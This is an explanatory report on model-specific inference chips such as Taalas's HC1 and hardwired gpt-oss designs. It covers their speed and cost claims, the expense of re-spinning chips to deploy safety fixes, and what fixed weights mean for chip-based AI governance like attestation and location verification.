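# Model-specific inference chips and what they mean for hardware-based AI governance and safety research

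## From general-purpose GPUs to chips built for one model

A model-specific inference chip is a computer chip that can run only one particular AI model. At the other end of the range is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a programmable chip that can run almost any AI model and many other kinds of program. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of revenue from AI chips. Between the two are chips that give up progressively more flexibility in exchange for speed and lower energy use. These design choices affect safety researchers, who need to alter models, sometimes long after release. They also affect AI governance, because some proposals depend on checking where chips are, what they run and who controls the model on them.

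### Weights, training and inference

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, long sequences of simple arithmetic whose result depends on the input and on a very large set of numbers called weights. A model's architecture is the arrangement of that arithmetic, including the number of layers and what each one computes and passes on. Nearly all large language models, which generate text, share one architecture, the transformer, introduced in 2017. Two transformers with the same layout can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

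*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified account of a model's life in two main phases, development and deployment. During development, engineers choose the architecture and then train the model, a process that repeatedly adjusts its weights as it works through vast amounts of data. They usually then adjust the model further, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples or training it on human feedback. During deployment, people use the finished model, often running many copies at once. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference.

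Inference reads a model's weights without changing them. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, rely on this when they propose storing weights in flash memory, which wears out if it is rewritten too often. On an ordinary chip, the weights are data in memory, so a developer who finds a dangerous flaw can train a corrected version and load it onto the same machines. A manufacturer that expects the weights never to change can instead hardwire them into the physical structure of a model-specific chip, where nobody can overwrite them.

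### The memory bottleneck

The attraction of hardwiring comes from the way language models produce text. They work in tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. In a first phase, which engineers call prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel. Then comes decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it. For every new token the chip has to run through the model again, and since the weights are usually far too large to keep beside the arithmetic circuits, it has to fetch them from memory again as well. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which cuts the traffic, though all the weights must still be in memory.)

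Take a model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The weights occupy 8 gigabytes (GB), so serving a single user means moving about 8 GB per token, and an answer of 500 tokens moves about 4,000 GB. Patel and Singh derive a simple ceiling on speed from this:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Bandwidth here is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, which limits it to about 420 tokens per second. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires about 16 billion operations. The H100 can perform some 990 trillion operations per second, enough for around 60,000 tokens. With a single user, its arithmetic circuits therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time. Adding more circuits would not raise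 the limit, but storing each weight in 4 bits would double it.

Operators reduce the problem by serving many users together. Etched, a start-up that designs chips for transformers, explains that the chip loads the weights once for a whole batch and reuses them for every token in it. Etched argues that batching makes arithmetic the limit, and its calculations support this for the traffic it assumes, 2,048 input tokens for every 128 output tokens. It is doubtful how well that mix still describes actual use. Ma and Patterson point to "reasoning" models, which generate long intermediate text before they answer, all of it in the decode phase.

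Batching also does little to reduce reads of the key-value cache, the model's working record of the conversation so far, because each user has a separate cache that the chip rereads for every token. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, Patel and Singh put the cache at about half a gigabyte for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 17 GB for one of 128,000. The larger figure is slightly more than the size of the model's weights at 16 bits. The cache grows with every token, so even a chip with hardwired weights needs some rewritable memory.

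The arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. Today's data-centre chips mostly get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted next to the processor. The price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Some companies have tried to keep the model's weights on the processor itself, in a fast but bulky type of memory called SRAM. One Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so serving a model with 70 billion weights takes around 576 of them. Groq and its competitor Cerebras both later had to add external memory.

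Hardwiring a model's weights into a chip removes the need to fetch them from memory. Ljubisa Bajic co-founded the chip company Taalas on this idea. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, he attributes much of the cost and complexity of current hardware, including stacked memory and liquid cooling, to the separation of memory from computation.

### A scale of specialisation

Chips for AI fall roughly into five steps, which differ in what an owner can still change after manufacture.

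| Step | Example | Weights | Architecture | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose GPU | NVIDIA H100 | Replaceable | Any | Training, inference and non-AI computing |
| General AI ASIC | Google TPU | Replaceable | Any that suits large matrix operations | Machine learning, both training and inference |
| Chip for language-model inference | OpenAI Jalapeño | Replaceable | Any large language model, according to OpenAI | Running language models |
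| Architecture-specific chip | Etched Sohu | Replaceable | Transformers only | Running transformers, for text, images or video |
| Model-specific chip | Taalas HC1 | Fixed, apart from small adapters | Fixed | Running one model |

GPUs began as processors for computer graphics. They do many calculations in parallel, which also suits them to algorithms that work on large blocks of data, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*. Neural networks are such algorithms. An owner can switch a GPU from one model to another, or from inference back to training, by changing the software.

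An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one class of task. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is an ASIC for machine learning. Its circuits perform operations on large matrices, or grids of numbers, and these operations make up most of the work in a neural network. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU*, code must pass through a particular compiler before a TPU can run it. Users can still change a model's weights and architecture, although a new architecture that made little use of large matrices would gain little from the hardware. TPUs are also becoming more specialised. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduces one design for training and another for inference.

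OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is built specifically to run language models. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a "blank-slate design" for this purpose and intends it to work with all language models, present and future. OpenAI reports that the chip ran three models in later tests, two of them from other developers, so an owner can evidently change both the weights and the model.

An architecture-specific chip runs any model of one design and runs others badly or not at all. Sohu, which Etched announced in 2024, is built for transformers. It cannot run convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition, and Etched concedes that its chips "will be useless" if another architecture replaces the transformer. The steps overlap, because Etched intends Sohu to run transformers that generate images as well as text, a wider range of tasks than a chip for language models alone would handle.

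A model-specific chip also fixes the model's weights. Taalas's HC1 contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* confirms that the chip cannot run any other model. According to Bajic, users can still change the size of the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and add a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model without changing its main weights. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* that AMD, a large chipmaker, completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026.

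Patel and Singh conclude that specialised chips pay off for stable, high-volume work, while GPUs remain the default for training and for work that needs flexibility. Each step towards specialisation is therefore a stronger bet that the workload will stay the same. The buyer of a TPU is betting that AI will continue to consist largely of matrix arithmetic, while the buyer of an HC1 needs one set of weights to stay worth running until the chip has earned back its price.

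### Why governance proposals turn to chips

Policymakers who want to know what AI developers are doing, or to stop some of it, have few physical things they can control. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and no one can reliably recall a file once it has spread. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are different in four ways. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Access to chips is excludable, because a seller or a government can withhold a physical object. Computing power is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and work out what they could do together. Finally, a few companies dominate key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues use these properties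 to derive possible policies, including an international registry of AI chips and ways of monitoring workloads that protect the user's privacy.

Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a given capability requires, and that a narrow model can be dangerous without much computing power. Controls on chips could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs the controls, which is one reason the group would exempt small-scale computing.

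Counting chips at the point of sale says little about what happens to them later. American exporters and officials have no reliable way of knowing who holds an AI chip once it has left the country, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, points out. Hence the interest in using the hardware itself, for which four terms are basic:

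- A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip to enforce a rule or to prove that the user followed it, much as security hardware in an iPhone blocks unauthorised applications.
- Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or about what it is running.
- Workload verification means checking that chips did the computation their owner declared.
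- Location verification means checking, remotely or on site, that a chip is where it is supposed to be, for instance by timing its reply to a signal from a server, which puts an upper limit on its distance from that server.

Some of the necessary technology is already in commercial use. Google, for example, checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS cautions that commercial versions generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A government that exported chips to a rival would have to expect such an attacker.

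These proposals mostly concern flexible data-centre chips. A count of GPUs indicates what their owner could train or run, because GPUs can be used for any model. A count of hardwired chips means something different, because they cannot train a new model and each can run only the model built into it. An inspector might welcome that certainty, but the model's developer might not, because they can no longer correct the model by loading new weights. Little published work addresses these effects directly. It remains unclear whether specialisation slows changes to models, including changes that make them safer, and whether it makes chips easier or harder to govern.

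## Taalas's HC1, a chip with one model in its circuits

Taalas, a Toronto start-up of about 25 people, announced the HC1 in February 2026. On its product page, Taalas calls the chip a "technology demonstrator". The public could try it through a free chatbot, and developers could apply to use it as an online service. Bajic says Taalas chose Llama 3.1 8B because the model was small and its weights were openly available.

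### How the chip runs the model

The HC1 has two kinds of memory, both on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, described them in an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. Mask-programmed read-only memory (ROM) holds the model's 8 billion weights. A photomask is the stencil a factory uses to print one layer of a chip, and in this kind of memory the printed pattern is the data. SRAM holds everything that has to change, including the key-value cache and any adapters.

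Taalas has not published a circuit-level description, but Kharya's outline and the standard workings of a transformer give the main steps in producing a token:

1. The system turns the latest token into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The list passes through the model's layers in order. In each layer, the circuits multiply it by the weights at the place where the ROM holds them.
3. Each layer adds an entry for the new token to the key-value cache in SRAM and reads the entries for earlier tokens.
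4. If the owner has loaded an adapter, the chip computes its contribution from the extra weights in SRAM and adds it to the result from the fixed weights.
5. After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token. The system picks one and starts again.

Taalas reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second, or about 59 microseconds per token. The HC1 does this without external high-bandwidth memory. A conventional chip could not fetch the weights that quickly. Even at 3 bits each, they would occupy 3 GB, and reading them 17,000 times a second would take 51,000 GB per second of bandwidth, about fifteen times what an H100 has.

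The ROM is the least understood part of the design. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits of a weight and also performs the multiplication. He called the method fully digital and "a clever trick that we don't want to broadcast". Some outside readers of Taalas's patent filings have proposed an explanation, which the company has not confirmed. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so the chip could multiply each incoming number by all 16 once and send the products along shared wires. Each weight would then be just a connection to the wire that carries the right product, with one transistor to pass the result on. If this is correct, the approach depends on low-precision weights, because 8-bit weights would require 256 products for each incoming number.

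### Speed, power and quality

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process, which is several years old. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one piece. Bajic says that one card draws about 200 watts and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor who worked for Taalas on evaluation and fine-tuning, gives around 250 watts per card, perhaps because it divides the server's total by ten.

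Taalas's headline claim is that the HC1 is nearly ten times faster than the state of the art. The comparison is with Cerebras, the fastest of its competitors on this model. Against NVIDIA's H200, a GPU with more memory bandwidth than the H100, the advantage is more than seventyfold. heise online gives these figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| System | Tokens per second per user | Who supplied the figure |
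|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| NVIDIA H200 | about 230 | NVIDIA |

Journalists who tried the chatbot saw speeds close to what Taalas claims. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second for typical questions and 0.064 seconds to outline a 14-chapter book. CNX Software took its numbers from the chatbot's own display, so they are not an independent benchmark, although it would be hard to fake an answer that appears instantly.

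The comparison with GPUs needs two adjustments, the first for the size of the weights. An H200 can read about 4,800 GB per second, which limits it to 300 tokens per second if each weight takes 16 bits. NVIDIA's figure of 230 therefore appears to be for 16-bit weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would raise the limit to 1,200 tokens per second, and the HC1 would still be about fourteen times faster.

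Another adjustment matters more to anyone paying for the hardware, because these are speeds for one user and a GPU normally serves many at once. An H200 that gave each of a hundred users half of its single-user speed would produce 11,500 tokens per second in total, not far below the HC1. Cost per token would be a fairer measure, but few figures are public. The Kaitchup compares 0.75 cents per million tokens for the HC1 with the 10 cents that Cerebras charges, but doesn't say whether the HC1 figure is a cost or a price. Taalas had not announced a price for the chip when heise online reported on it. Bajic claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as existing hardware, but that is also the company's own figure.

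He also claims a tenfold saving in power, but the baseline is unclear. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) takes it to be the H200. But NVIDIA rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, only about three times the draw of an HC1 card, so the claim cannot be a simple chip-to-chip comparison.

Some of the HC1's speed comes from rounding the model's weights, known as quantization, which lowers the quality of its answers. Taalas stores some weights in 3 bits and others in 6, so each can take only 8 or 64 values, compared with about 65,000 at 16 bits. Bajic concedes that this causes "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks", and The Kaitchup, whose author had good reason to be favorable, finds that it clearly harms the model. Neither publishes test scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the HC1's answers are than those from the same model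 on a GPU. Bajic expects the second-generation chip, the HC2, to do better with a standard 4-bit format.

Rounding also matters for safety testing because it changes a model's behaviour a little. A developer who tested Llama 3.1 8B at full precision would have tested a slightly different model from the one in the chip.

### What an owner can still change

The owner of an HC1 can set the context length, load adapters, and write the prompt that the model reads before the user's message. The owner can also change the filters that check input and output, since these can run as separate programs on the server that holds the cards. The main weights, the number and arrangement of the layers, and the precision of the stored numbers are fixed for the life of the chip.

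Adapters give the owner the most control over the model itself. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + BAx

W stays in ROM. A and B are two much thinner matrices that the owner trains elsewhere and loads into SRAM. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many. A higher rank allows a larger correction, and The Kaitchup describes "endless possibilities" for people who are good at training adapters. That optimism may be justified for tone, format or a specialised vocabulary, but the original weights still contribute to every result, and an adapter can only offset them.

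Adapters and the key-value cache also share the same SRAM, and there cannot be much of it. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit. If the 8 billion weights use one transistor each, about 45 billion transistors remain, enough for 0.94 GB of SRAM if the chip had no other circuits. That would hold a conversation of roughly 7,000 tokens with the cache at 16 bits, based on Patel and Singh's figures for a model of this size. The real limit at 16 bits must be lower because the chip needs other circuits, but storing the cache in fewer bits would raise it.

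Llama 3.1 8B can handle up to 128,000 tokens. Storing the cache for that many tokens, even at 4 bits per value, would take about 200 billion transistors for SRAM alone, roughly four times as many as the whole chip has. The server could hold part of the cache in its own memory, but then the chip would again have to wait for data. Bajic's announcement gives no maximum context length. Taalas ran its published speed test with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a length that suits short exchanges much better than long documents or extended work by an AI agent.

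### Two metal layers and two months

Taalas addresses the problem of fixed weights by making new chips quickly. A chip has transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them, and a factory normally needs a new set of photomasks for each new design. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and The Next Platform reports that both are metal layers.

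XPU.pub, a site that analyses processors, describes the design as predefined tiles combined with mask-programmed ROM. The transistors can therefore stay the same while the wiring above them determines what each one stores. Chip companies sold similar designs in the early 2000s as "structured ASICs". A factory can, in principle, make wafers up to the layer at which the designs diverge, keep them in stock and add the remaining layers when an order arrives. Taalas has not said whether it does this, but doing so would help explain the short schedule. The shared base also restricts the choice of model. A model that needed operations the tiles could not perform, or more weights than they could hold, would require more than two new masks.

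Bajic claims that Taalas can turn a previously unseen model into hardware in two months. Reports differ on what those two months cover. The Next Platform describes them as running from receiving the weights to having working cards that perform inference. SiliconANGLE gives two months as the "tape-out time". Tape-out is when a designer hands a finished design to the factory, so if the two months ended there, manufacturing, packaging and testing would take additional time.

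The HC1 is weak evidence about whether Taalas can meet its claimed two-month turnaround. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about nineteen months before Taalas announced the chip. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, infers that the company has "quite a long lead time" for new models. This may overstate the lead time, since Taalas also had to design the whole platform during those months. The company's second model, a mid-sized one with reasoning abilities, would be a better test because it was planned to reuse the HC1 platform. Bajic expected it in Taalas's labs in spring 2026 and in the online service shortly afterwards. There has been no public sign of its release, and in August SiliconANGLE still described the HC1 as Taalas's first test chip. The two-month turnaround therefore remains a company claim without a public demonstration.

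### Frontier-size models

The most capable models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, far too many for one chip. According to Kharya, the HC1 platform holds 8 billion per chip and the next generation will hold up to 20 billion. Taalas intends to divide larger models across many cards, each holding some of the layers and passing its result to the next. Ordinary links between the cards are fast enough for this. For a model the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the list of numbers passed between layers is about 8 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is 140 megabytes per second, well under 1% of what a modern server slot can carry.

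Taalas's multi-chip example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Zuhair, in *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*, reports 12,000 tokens per second per user on 30 chips, while The Next Platform guesses that the model would need around 35. The Kaitchup notes that the result is simulated and estimates the cost at 7.6 cents per million tokens. The simulation evidently assumes the density of Taalas's next-generation chip, because R1 would fill 84 chips at the HC1's 8 billion weights per chip.

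Kharya also says that a model with trillions of parameters (another word for weights) would need only a "few tens of chips". At his figure of 20 billion parameters per chip, one trillion would take 50 chips and three trillion would take 150. Each chip would hold a different part of the model and would presumably need its own version of the two custom layers, so replacing a frontier model would mean making dozens of new designs at once.

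R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, as many of the largest models now are, and this type suits hardwiring less well. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. On a GPU, this saves a lot of arithmetic and memory traffic, and the idle weights are stored in comparatively cheap memory. In a hardwired chip, every weight has its own multiplying circuit, so roughly 94% of those circuits would contribute nothing to a given token. Serving many users at once would use more of the circuits, provided that the users' tokens went to different experts. Taalas's simulation suggests that the design would still be very fast, but the buyer would be paying for a lot of silicon that is idle at any moment.

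Bajic planned to deploy a frontier model on the HC2 in the winter of 2026. The Next Platform expected a version of Llama, DeepSeek or both by the end of the year. As of early December, Taalas has not publicly shown one, though most of the winter remains.

### AMD's purchase

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and the deal closed on 17 November. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, as 박 reports from AMD's quarterly filing, with up to $1.4 billion depending on conditions Taalas has yet to meet. Even the unconditional part is a large sum for a company that had spent $30 million on its first product. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD was also paying for the two-month design cycle and for a team that knows its technology well. Bajic and another founder, Drago Ignjatovic, had worked at AMD.

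AMD plans to build Taalas's technology into its future AI chips and to sell systems that combine it with Instinct, its line of data-centre GPUs. SiliconANGLE reports that AMD plans to put the chips in its Helios racks and have customers program them through ROCm, its existing GPU software. In its announcement, AMD did not name a product or date, or say how the two kinds of chip would divide the work.

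Pairing the HC1 with GPUs could reduce some of its limits. A GPU in the same rack could run a newer model for difficult requests, or a separate filter model that its owner can update at any time. If a serious flaw were found in the hardwired model, the operator could move its traffic to the GPUs, up to their capacity, until new chips arrived.

### Whether one model can stay useful for long enough

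The main commercial objection to hardwiring models is that they tend to age faster than chips. heise online describes Llama 3.1 as already quite old for the field when the HC1 appeared, and notes that a compressed version of the 8B model runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. It also doubts that making new silicon for every model will be profitable at scale.

In reply, The Next Platform argues that major releases are getting further apart and that people become attached to particular models, as the complaints showed when OpenAI moved its customers to GPT-5. The first claim has not held up in 2026, as leading developers have released new models every few months or even weeks. The second is stronger and also applies to businesses. A company that has tested a model thoroughly on its own invoices or customer calls has good reason to keep it, because any replacement would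 have to be tested again. If the old model does the job, the company gains little from a more capable one and a good deal from lower running costs.

Kharya argues that training a model costs 100 times as much as a reasonable volume of custom chips for it. That may persuade a developer such as OpenAI, which pays for the training anyway, but it matters less to a company that uses a free model such as Llama, because the chips would be most of the company's cost.

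The Kaitchup suggests that speed can also make up for a weaker model. A system could generate several answers and keep the best, or let a reasoning model work for longer before it replies. At 17,000 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 0.6 seconds, compared with 43 seconds on an H200 at the speed NVIDIA reports. But a trace of that length would strain the HC1's SRAM, so the argument applies mainly to the chip's successors.

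Much then depends on how old the model is when the chips go into service. If Taalas can deliver in two months, a buyer starts with a model that is nearly new and can plan to replace the cards every year or two. A delay like the HC1's nineteen months would use up most of that period before the first card ran.

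## What it costs to change a hardwired model

How often an owner can replace a hardwired model depends on the price of each new version. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that price for gpt-oss 120B, an OpenAI model much larger than the one in the HC1. gpt-oss 120B has about 120 billion freely available weights, each stored in 4 bits. Most of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one is at Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips.

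Nobody has manufactured the design, and all the costs are estimates. Its designers laid out the main circuits for a 5-nanometre process, confirmed that the layout passed the standard design checks, and simulated the speed of the complete system.

### Why the direct approach costs $6 billion

The obvious way to hardwire a model is to give every weight its own small circuit, which multiplies an input by that weight and adds the result to a running total. A circuit for a 4-bit weight takes at least 200 transistors. A dense 5-nanometre process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 120 billion weights would need about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. A lithography machine can print only about 850 square millimetres in one piece, so the model would need more than 200 chips.

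A model hardwired across 200 chips needs 200 sets of photomasks, because each chip holds a different part of the model. Chips used together are usually identical, so the factory can print them all from one set. At about $30 million per set, 200 sets cost about $6 billion, not including the cost of manufacturing the chips.

### Routing inputs by weight

The remedy relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. A typical neuron in gpt-oss (the part of a layer that produces one output number) multiplies each of 2,880 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Many of those inputs must share the same weight, so the chip can group them:

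1. Each neuron's circuit has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value.
2. Metal wires carry each input to the region for its weight.
3. Each region adds up the inputs it receives. They arrive one binary digit at a time, so the region only has to count ones.
4. Each region multiplies its total by its weight value.
5. A small adder combines the 16 results.

Take a neuron with four inputs, 1, 4, 5 and 2, whose weights are 3, 2, 3 and 2. The direct calculation needs four multiplications:

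(3 × 1) + (2 × 4) + (3 × 5) + (2 × 2) = 30

The hardwired neuron sends the inputs 1 and 5 to the region for weight 3, and the inputs 4 and 2 to the region for weight 2. It then needs only two multiplications:

3 × (1 + 5) + 2 × (4 + 2) = 30

A full-size neuron needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. Only the wire routing encodes the weights. If retraining changes the second weight from 2 to 3, the manufacturer reroutes one wire. The neuron then computes 3 × (1 + 4 + 5) + 2 × 2 = 34 with the same arithmetic circuits.

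The group estimates that this layout is 15 times denser than the direct approach. The whole model fits on 16 chips of 827 square millimetres, each slightly larger than an HC1.

### Why the chips can share 60 of 70 masks

The circuits under the wires have to work for any set of weights. One neuron might use a certain value for 500 of its inputs and another for only 20, so the designers cannot fix the size of each region in advance. Every neuron has 106 counting blocks with 32 inputs each, and the wiring assigns blocks to regions as needed. The 2,880 inputs would fill exactly 90 blocks, and the other 16 leave room for one partly filled block per weight value, so any set of weights fits.

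As a result, the transistors and lower wiring are identical on all 16 chips, which differ only in the wires of metal layers 8 to 11, near the top. The chips share 60 of about 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. The finest features of a 5-nanometre chip require extreme ultraviolet light, and masks for it cost five to eight times as much as conventional masks. The wires in the upper layers are coarse enough to be made with conventional masks.

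Sixteen full sets of masks would cost $480 million. Sharing the masks that the chips have in common reduces this to about $65 million, including roughly $28 million for the common masks. Each chip also needs its own set of ten masks, which costs about $2.3 million, and changing the weights affects only these ten. Taalas reports an even smaller change for the HC1, which has two custom layers per chip.

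### How firm the estimates are

Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version costs $184 million, including masks, wafers, packaging, testing, licensed circuit designs, software tools and services. A re-spin that changes only the weights costs $44.3 million, of which $36.9 million is for 160 new masks and the rest is for wafers, packaging and testing.

In a January 2026 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues lowered the estimate for the first version of the chip to between $59 million and $124 million. The re-spin figure comes from the original paper and may be too high. Mask prices are also uncertain. *SPAD* (2025), a study of other specialised inference chips, leaves mask and design costs out of its cost model partly because companies seldom disclose them and "estimates vary widely".

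The comparison with GPUs is less reliable. The group compares one rack of the hardwired chips with 10,000 H100s over three years. If the weights change yearly, which means two re-spins, the rack costs $275 million and the GPUs cost $530 million. The group also credits the rack with 4.4 times the throughput, which gives 8.57 times as much output per dollar. In the revision, the group raises this to between 41.7 and 80.4 times, compared with a cluster it calls "OpenAI-scale".

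Both versions assume that an H100 produces only 45 tokens per second when it runs gpt-oss 120B, which is very low. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar*, a benchmark page from a chip research firm, gives a cost of $0.12 per million tokens on H100s that deliver 117 tokens per second to each user. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.17 per hour, so each chip must be processing about 2,700 tokens per second. The test uses about eight input tokens for every output token, so output alone would be around 300 tokens per second. At that rate, the original 8.57-fold advantage shrinks to about 1.3. This is only a rough correction because the tests used prompts of different lengths, but it is large enough to put the claimed savings in doubt, though it does not affect the mask estimates.

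### The price of a safety fix

Suppose a developer discovers that users can get a model to help with cyberattacks, and that the fix requires new weights, as some safety methods do. The cost of deploying the fix depends on the hardware. The figures below exclude training and testing, which the developer has to pay for on any hardware.

| Change | What the owner needs | Cost of each change |
|---|---|---|
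| Software update on GPUs | A new file of weights, about 60 GB | Close to zero |
| Adapter on a hardwired chip | A much smaller file, and a chip that accepts adapters | Close to zero |
| New weights, same architecture | 160 new masks and 16 new chip versions | $44.3 million |
| New architecture | A new base design and all new masks | Up to about $184 million |

If a small correction is enough, an adapter is by far the cheapest option for a hardwired chip. The HC1 supports adapters, but the gpt-oss design does not, and Liu and colleagues list them as future work, along with changes to the model's dimensions. The cost of the first version is the best available guide to the last row, although a manufacturer could probably reuse some of the tools and licensed circuits.

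Each re-spin costs $44.3 million, so monthly re-spins would cost about $532 million a year, slightly more than the group's estimate for owning and powering all 10,000 GPUs for three years. Without any updates, the hardwired rack is $344 million cheaper than the GPUs over those three years. That saving would pay for seven re-spins, or about one every five months.

Each fix would cost more for a larger model. Liu and colleagues estimate that a first hardwired version of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, would cost $462 million. At the density of the gpt-oss design, the model would fill about 130 chips, and every change of weights would cost around $300 million for the chips' individual masks alone.

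An owner who wants to limit these costs will collect fixes and release them together. With one re-spin a year, an owner who discovers a flaw at a random time will wait six months on average before the next order of masks. Ordering monthly would cut the average wait to about two weeks but cost twelve times as much.

### Manufacturing delay and installed chips

After the owner orders the masks, the factory still has to make them, process the wafers, and package and test the chips before anyone can install them. Liu and colleagues suggest saving time with partly finished wafers, which Taalas's design would also allow. Taalas's claim of two months is unproven, but it shows what a fast supplier hopes to achieve.

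Software can shorten the design stage. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) presents an open-source compiler that converts a model's weights into a mask pattern, provided that each weight is −1, 0 or +1. Pai put two different sets of weights through the same design process, and only the mask changed. Manufacturing is still slow. Pai's test chips were due for submission in 2026, with finished silicon expected in 2027. They are small chips on a shared production run that uses an old 130-nanometre process, so a large customer would probably have a shorter wait.

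When Pai rounded the full-precision weights of a Microsoft model, 1.5% of the results, or about 32 million weights, differed from Microsoft's own rounded version. A developer therefore has to test a safety fix on the exact values that will go into the masks, because a freshly rounded copy may behave differently. Pai also found three short circuits that the usual design-rule checks had missed. If a manufacturer discovered such a fault only in the finished chips, the safety fix would have to wait for another re-spin.

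Changing the model also means replacing the chips already in use. The $44.3 million includes new chips for one rack at most, so an operator with many racks would pay more. In consumer devices, replacement chips can become the main expense. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) describes another hardwired design that exists only on paper, for an older 28-nanometre process on which masks cost just $2 million to $3 million. The chips for a 7-billion-weight model cost $165 per device. Replacing them in 10,000 devices would cost about $4.2 million, most of it for masks. Replacing them in a million devices would cost about $167 million, almost all of it for chips.

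None of these figures includes shipping, labour or lost service. A company can send a software update to a million devices overnight, but to change a hardwired model, someone has to open or replace each device. Many owners would presumably not bother, so their devices would keep running the flawed model for years.

### The price of keeping weights replaceable

An architecture-specific chip can take new weights without a re-spin. *Exstill* (2026) proposes such a chip for small models, so that a new release is "a training run rather than a new chip". However, replaceable weights need extra circuitry to store them and to calculate with values the designer does not know in advance.

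In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) estimated how much extra hardware a chip needs to make its weights replaceable. Their circuits use superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, which work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each weight is a threshold that the circuit compares with a random number every clock cycle. A short, fixed chain of logic gates can make the comparison if the threshold never changes, but a replaceable threshold requires a full comparator and switches to handle positive and negative weights.

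| Image generator | Junctions with hardwired weights | Junctions with replaceable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simpler model | 0.50 million | 3.4 million, plus storage |
| Handwritten digits, four-step model | 2.78 million | 31 million, plus storage |
| Small pictures of clothing | 6.2 million | about 75 million, including storage |

The logic of the two digit generators grows by factors of 6.8 and 11, not counting storage for the weights. Kamal and Pedram expect the speed to stay the same, because it depends on the clock frequency and the number of ticks over which the circuit averages its output, and the larger comparators would not slow the clock. These results also come from design software and a cost model, not a manufactured chip.

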